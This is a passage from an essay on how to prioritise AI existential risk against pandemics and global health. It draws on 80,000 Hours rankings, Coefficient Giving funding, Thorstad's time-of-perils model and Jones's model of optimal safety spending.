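80,000 Hours suggests that doubling resources might solve 10% to 100% of an easy problem but only 1% of a hard one. Tractability can therefore change a problem's priority by a factor of ten or more, whereas raising *p* from 50% to 100% only doubles the scale of AI risk. Nobody has a good measurement of how much doubling safety research would lower *c*.

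Neglectedness is easier to estimate. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI, and its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at about 1,000. Preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of spending on climate change.

### The case for putting AI first

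In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people should care about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. A superintelligence that turns out well could protect people from advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both technologies, because nanotechnology wouldn't protect them from superintelligence.

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%. So there can be a case for hastening even the most dangerous technology. Bostrom acknowledged that this argument assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers used the delay to lower its risk from 10% to below 5.3%, developing nanotechnology first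 would be safer.

Safety research is more urgent if there is little time before the singularity, because it has to be done by then, while people could finish much other work afterwards with the help of superintelligent machines. This argument holds only if the singularity comes fairly early and the machines might be helpful.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as top problems since 2016. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list in June 2025, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). In March 2026, the list ranked loss of control over AI first, people using AI to seize power second and pandemics third. A group of newer concerns, most of them about AI, came next, followed by conflict between great powers, animal suffering, global health and climate change.

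The 80,000 Hours list is advice about where one more person can do the most good, given what everybody else is doing. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways, and it names the assumptions that matter most. Global health might come first if it gave up its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects, and also stopped counting animals. If it cared only about people alive today but still expected transformative AGI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top. An early date for AGI can therefore support this ranking even without concern for the distant future.

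Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has shifted its spending in the same direction. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that as of September 2026 it expected to exceed $1 billion for the year. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the funder's total for 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI received at most about 35% of it.

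Coefficient Giving is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money today is worth more to them than money in two years. These decisions show what well-informed funders believe, but they don't add much to the evidence, because 80,000 Hours bases its ranking partly on advice from Coefficient Giving.

### A century of problems in ten years

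MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the matter is urgent but think preparation has to cover much more than alignment. They imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. But people wouldn't think ten times as fast, and elections and treaty negotiations would take about as long as before.

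"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses the term "grand challenges" for the most important decisions that an intelligence explosion would force on people. A development qualifies if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include an AI takeover, dictators with armies of loyal robots, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space and the effect of AI on what people believe. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would be a grand challenge but not an existential catastrophe, so it wouldn't appear in a ranking of existential risks.

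One reply is the "all or nothing" view that only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence would solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, years of searching for drugs without it would add little. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, because they expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the intelligence explosion.

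By their test, a challenge can wait if superintelligence will arrive in time to help. Some challenges come too early. For example, a small group could use less advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have removed it. Other challenges come later, but the chance to deal with them disappears early. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They can agree to share only while neither knows who will win, since the winner would have no reason to sign. Early work is also worthwhile if it makes AI advice available sooner, improves it or gives more people access to it.

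By this test, pandemic defences shouldn't wait, because engineered pathogens may become a serious threat before any superintelligence can stop them. But the test requires forecasting the order of inventions, and a wrong forecast could lead people to postpone urgent work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparing for an intelligence explosion to buying home insurance. They consider an explosion more likely than not this century, and point out that much of the preparation would waste little if it doesn't happen. This argument is convincing for measures such as training civil servants to use AI or drafting rules for space, but less so for slowing AI development, which they also discuss, because people would lose years of AI's benefits if the danger wasn't real.

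### Whether a high risk makes safety work less valuable

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk can make it less valuable to reduce that risk. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, preventing a catastrophe in this one probably only postpones the end.

In the simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

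*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and if *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999. Now suppose a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance that it saves the world is *f* × *r*. A world that gets through this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting both this century and everything after it, so the project is worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk *r* cancels out, so reducing it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether it starts at 20% or 0.2%. Reducing it by one percentage point, however, is worth half a century if it starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

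The result changes if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends if people survive it. The table gives Thorstad's values for a project that reduces this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during that period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
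| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. He finds little detail behind the hope that humanity will grow wiser. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk falls towards zero. But in that model, consumption causes the risk, while most people who fear a catastrophe worry about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

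Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of space settlement as another possible way out. A pandemic or an asteroid could hardly kill people on many planets at once, but distance might be poor protection from a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, because he thinks that question is too large for one paper. Yet this possibility matters most for the two-century question. If *p* is high and the singularity goes well, the dangerous period might last less than two centuries. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the explosion to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years.

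Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the project's value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% a century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The project is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against someone who is nearly certain that the risk will stay high, but much weaker against someone who is unsure.

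### How much to spend

The time-of-perils argument concerns the value of the distant future, but reducing existential risk also protects people alive today. Charles Jones, whose theory of growth underlies the models of AI research, calculated how much spending that benefit alone would justify (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

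In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for some years, and then face a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years. With a cautious estimate of 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8%.

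The full model gives a much larger answer. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk ten years away, half of which spending could eliminate, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the eliminable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
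|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the eliminable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Risk is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

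The risk in the model depends on both the arrival probability and *c*. Suppose *c* is 10% and every such catastrophe kills everyone. If the yearly chance of a singularity is constant and gives even odds over two centuries, the chance within ten years is 3.4%, and the risk of extinction is 0.34%. With Jones's other baseline values, his equation puts the best amount to spend on reducing that risk at about 4% of GDP. If the median arrival is ten years away, the risk is 5% and the best amount is about a third of GDP. Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best amount is zero.

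The effectiveness of spending is the weakest assumption. Jones chose a wide range for it without data on what safety research achieves, and Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff already limits how fast it can expand. His result is a good reason to spend far more than we do now if useful projects exist, but it can't show that they exist.

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's calculation with what countries spend on asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, American spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Few other countries spend much, since they benefit from American and European work for free. The temptation to rely on others may be stronger for AI, because a country that restricts its own developers gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Her comparison makes it doubtful that governments will spend the amount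 Jones calculates, though it doesn't show that the amount is too high.

### Whose values and whose decisions

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to how the field defines its subject. They call the field's most influential tradition a "Techno-Utopian Approach" that combines three beliefs: people should explore ways of becoming more than human; the best outcome contains the largest total of well-being, however many people share it; and effects on the distant future often matter most. They think few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second belief.

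If the definition of existential catastrophe rests on these beliefs, it has odd results. Both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be existential catastrophes. Someone who doesn't think the two belong in the same category should give more weight to estimates of extinction. For AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction is far below Ord's 10% estimate of existential catastrophe.

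In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley answer the moral objection by arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's model supports them, since it justifies large spending without counting future people. But such arguments justify only what living people would pay for their own safety, not extreme sacrifices for the distant future.

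Cremer and Kemp's other concern is "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of combining all AI development in one project, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but could also give a few people enormous power. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't remove this danger if it leaves out such side effects. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and let many more people judge their proposals. This seems most important for measures that are hard to reverse, though a short window might not leave enough time for public deliberation.

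### Harms that don't wait for a singularity

About ten million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that can be prevented or managed very cheaply, according to 80,000 Hours. That is 100 million deaths over ten years. A 1% chance of human extinction within ten years means about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. For someone who counts only those people, the two problems are similar in scale, and fighting malaria and tuberculosis has the advantage that doctors already know what works.

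The case for some spending on these illnesses therefore doesn't depend on *p*, but the best division of a budget does. If the risk of extinction within ten years were 5%, the expected deaths would be 400 million. The value of working on slower problems also depends on *p*. A flood defence that won't be needed until 2120 is less valuable to someone who expects superintelligent engineers by 2060, while a child with malaria needs treatment now either way.

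Returns also diminish as more money goes to a problem, so a large funder rarely does best by putting all its money into one. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for global health and farm animals as well. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reports that Coefficient Giving set aside money for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and a newsletter by Klemin puts the amount at $175 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another programme of $10–30 million for research and policy to make sure that AI improves health, especially in poorer countries.

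### Arrival in 5, 50 or 150 years

If a singularity arrives in five years, most of the politicians and executives who will have to deal with it are already in office or will be soon. Students starting a doctorate now would barely have finished their training by then. Money would do the most good if it went to existing teams that can test safety methods on current systems, and to work on rules that governments can adopt quickly.

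If the singularity is fifty years away rather than five, training researchers, founding institutes and negotiating treaties become much more worthwhile. Researchers should also study methods that don't depend on today's designs, because AI may look very different by then. At Ord's rate, engineered pandemics would have a 1.7% chance of causing an existential catastrophe before the singularity, ten times the figure for a five-year wait.

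If the wait is 150 years, that chance is 5%, and little of today's technical work on AI is likely to remain useful. Funders might do better to reduce other dangers, build lasting institutions or save their money. At 2% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to $19.5 million in 150 years, if the fund survives and its trustees keep to its purpose.

The moral argument for reducing the risk also depends on when a singularity would come. Jones's baseline counts the roughly forty years that an average American has left. A risk fifty years away threatens none of those years, so the case for reducing it has to rest on the interests of younger people and later generations, and at 150 years on those of later generations alone. The moral assumptions that Cremer and Kemp criticise therefore matter more the later a singularity comes.

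A last example compares two projects that cost the same. The first would reduce a *c* of 10% by a hundredth if a singularity came today. The second reduces the yearly risk from engineered pandemics by a hundredth. Each project loses 2% of its effect every year as knowledge and equipment go out of date. In this example, a singularity ends the pandemic risk.

| Singularity arrives in | AI project removes | Pandemic project removes |
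|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.090 percentage points | 0.002 |
| 50 years | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 150 years | 0.005 | 0.016 |

The AI project is about 55 times as good as the other project if the singularity is five years away, but less than a third as good if it is 150 years away. If neither project's effect faded, the AI project would still come first at 150 years, with 0.095 points against 0.050, so a funder who expects a late singularity should look for AI work with lasting effects.

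Nobody knows when the singularity will come, but even a small chance of an early date strongly affects which project is the better choice. If it will arrive in either five years or 150 years, the AI project is better when the chance of five years exceeds about 12%. In this example the singularity is certain to arrive within two centuries, so *p* is 100% and the choice depends entirely on the timing.
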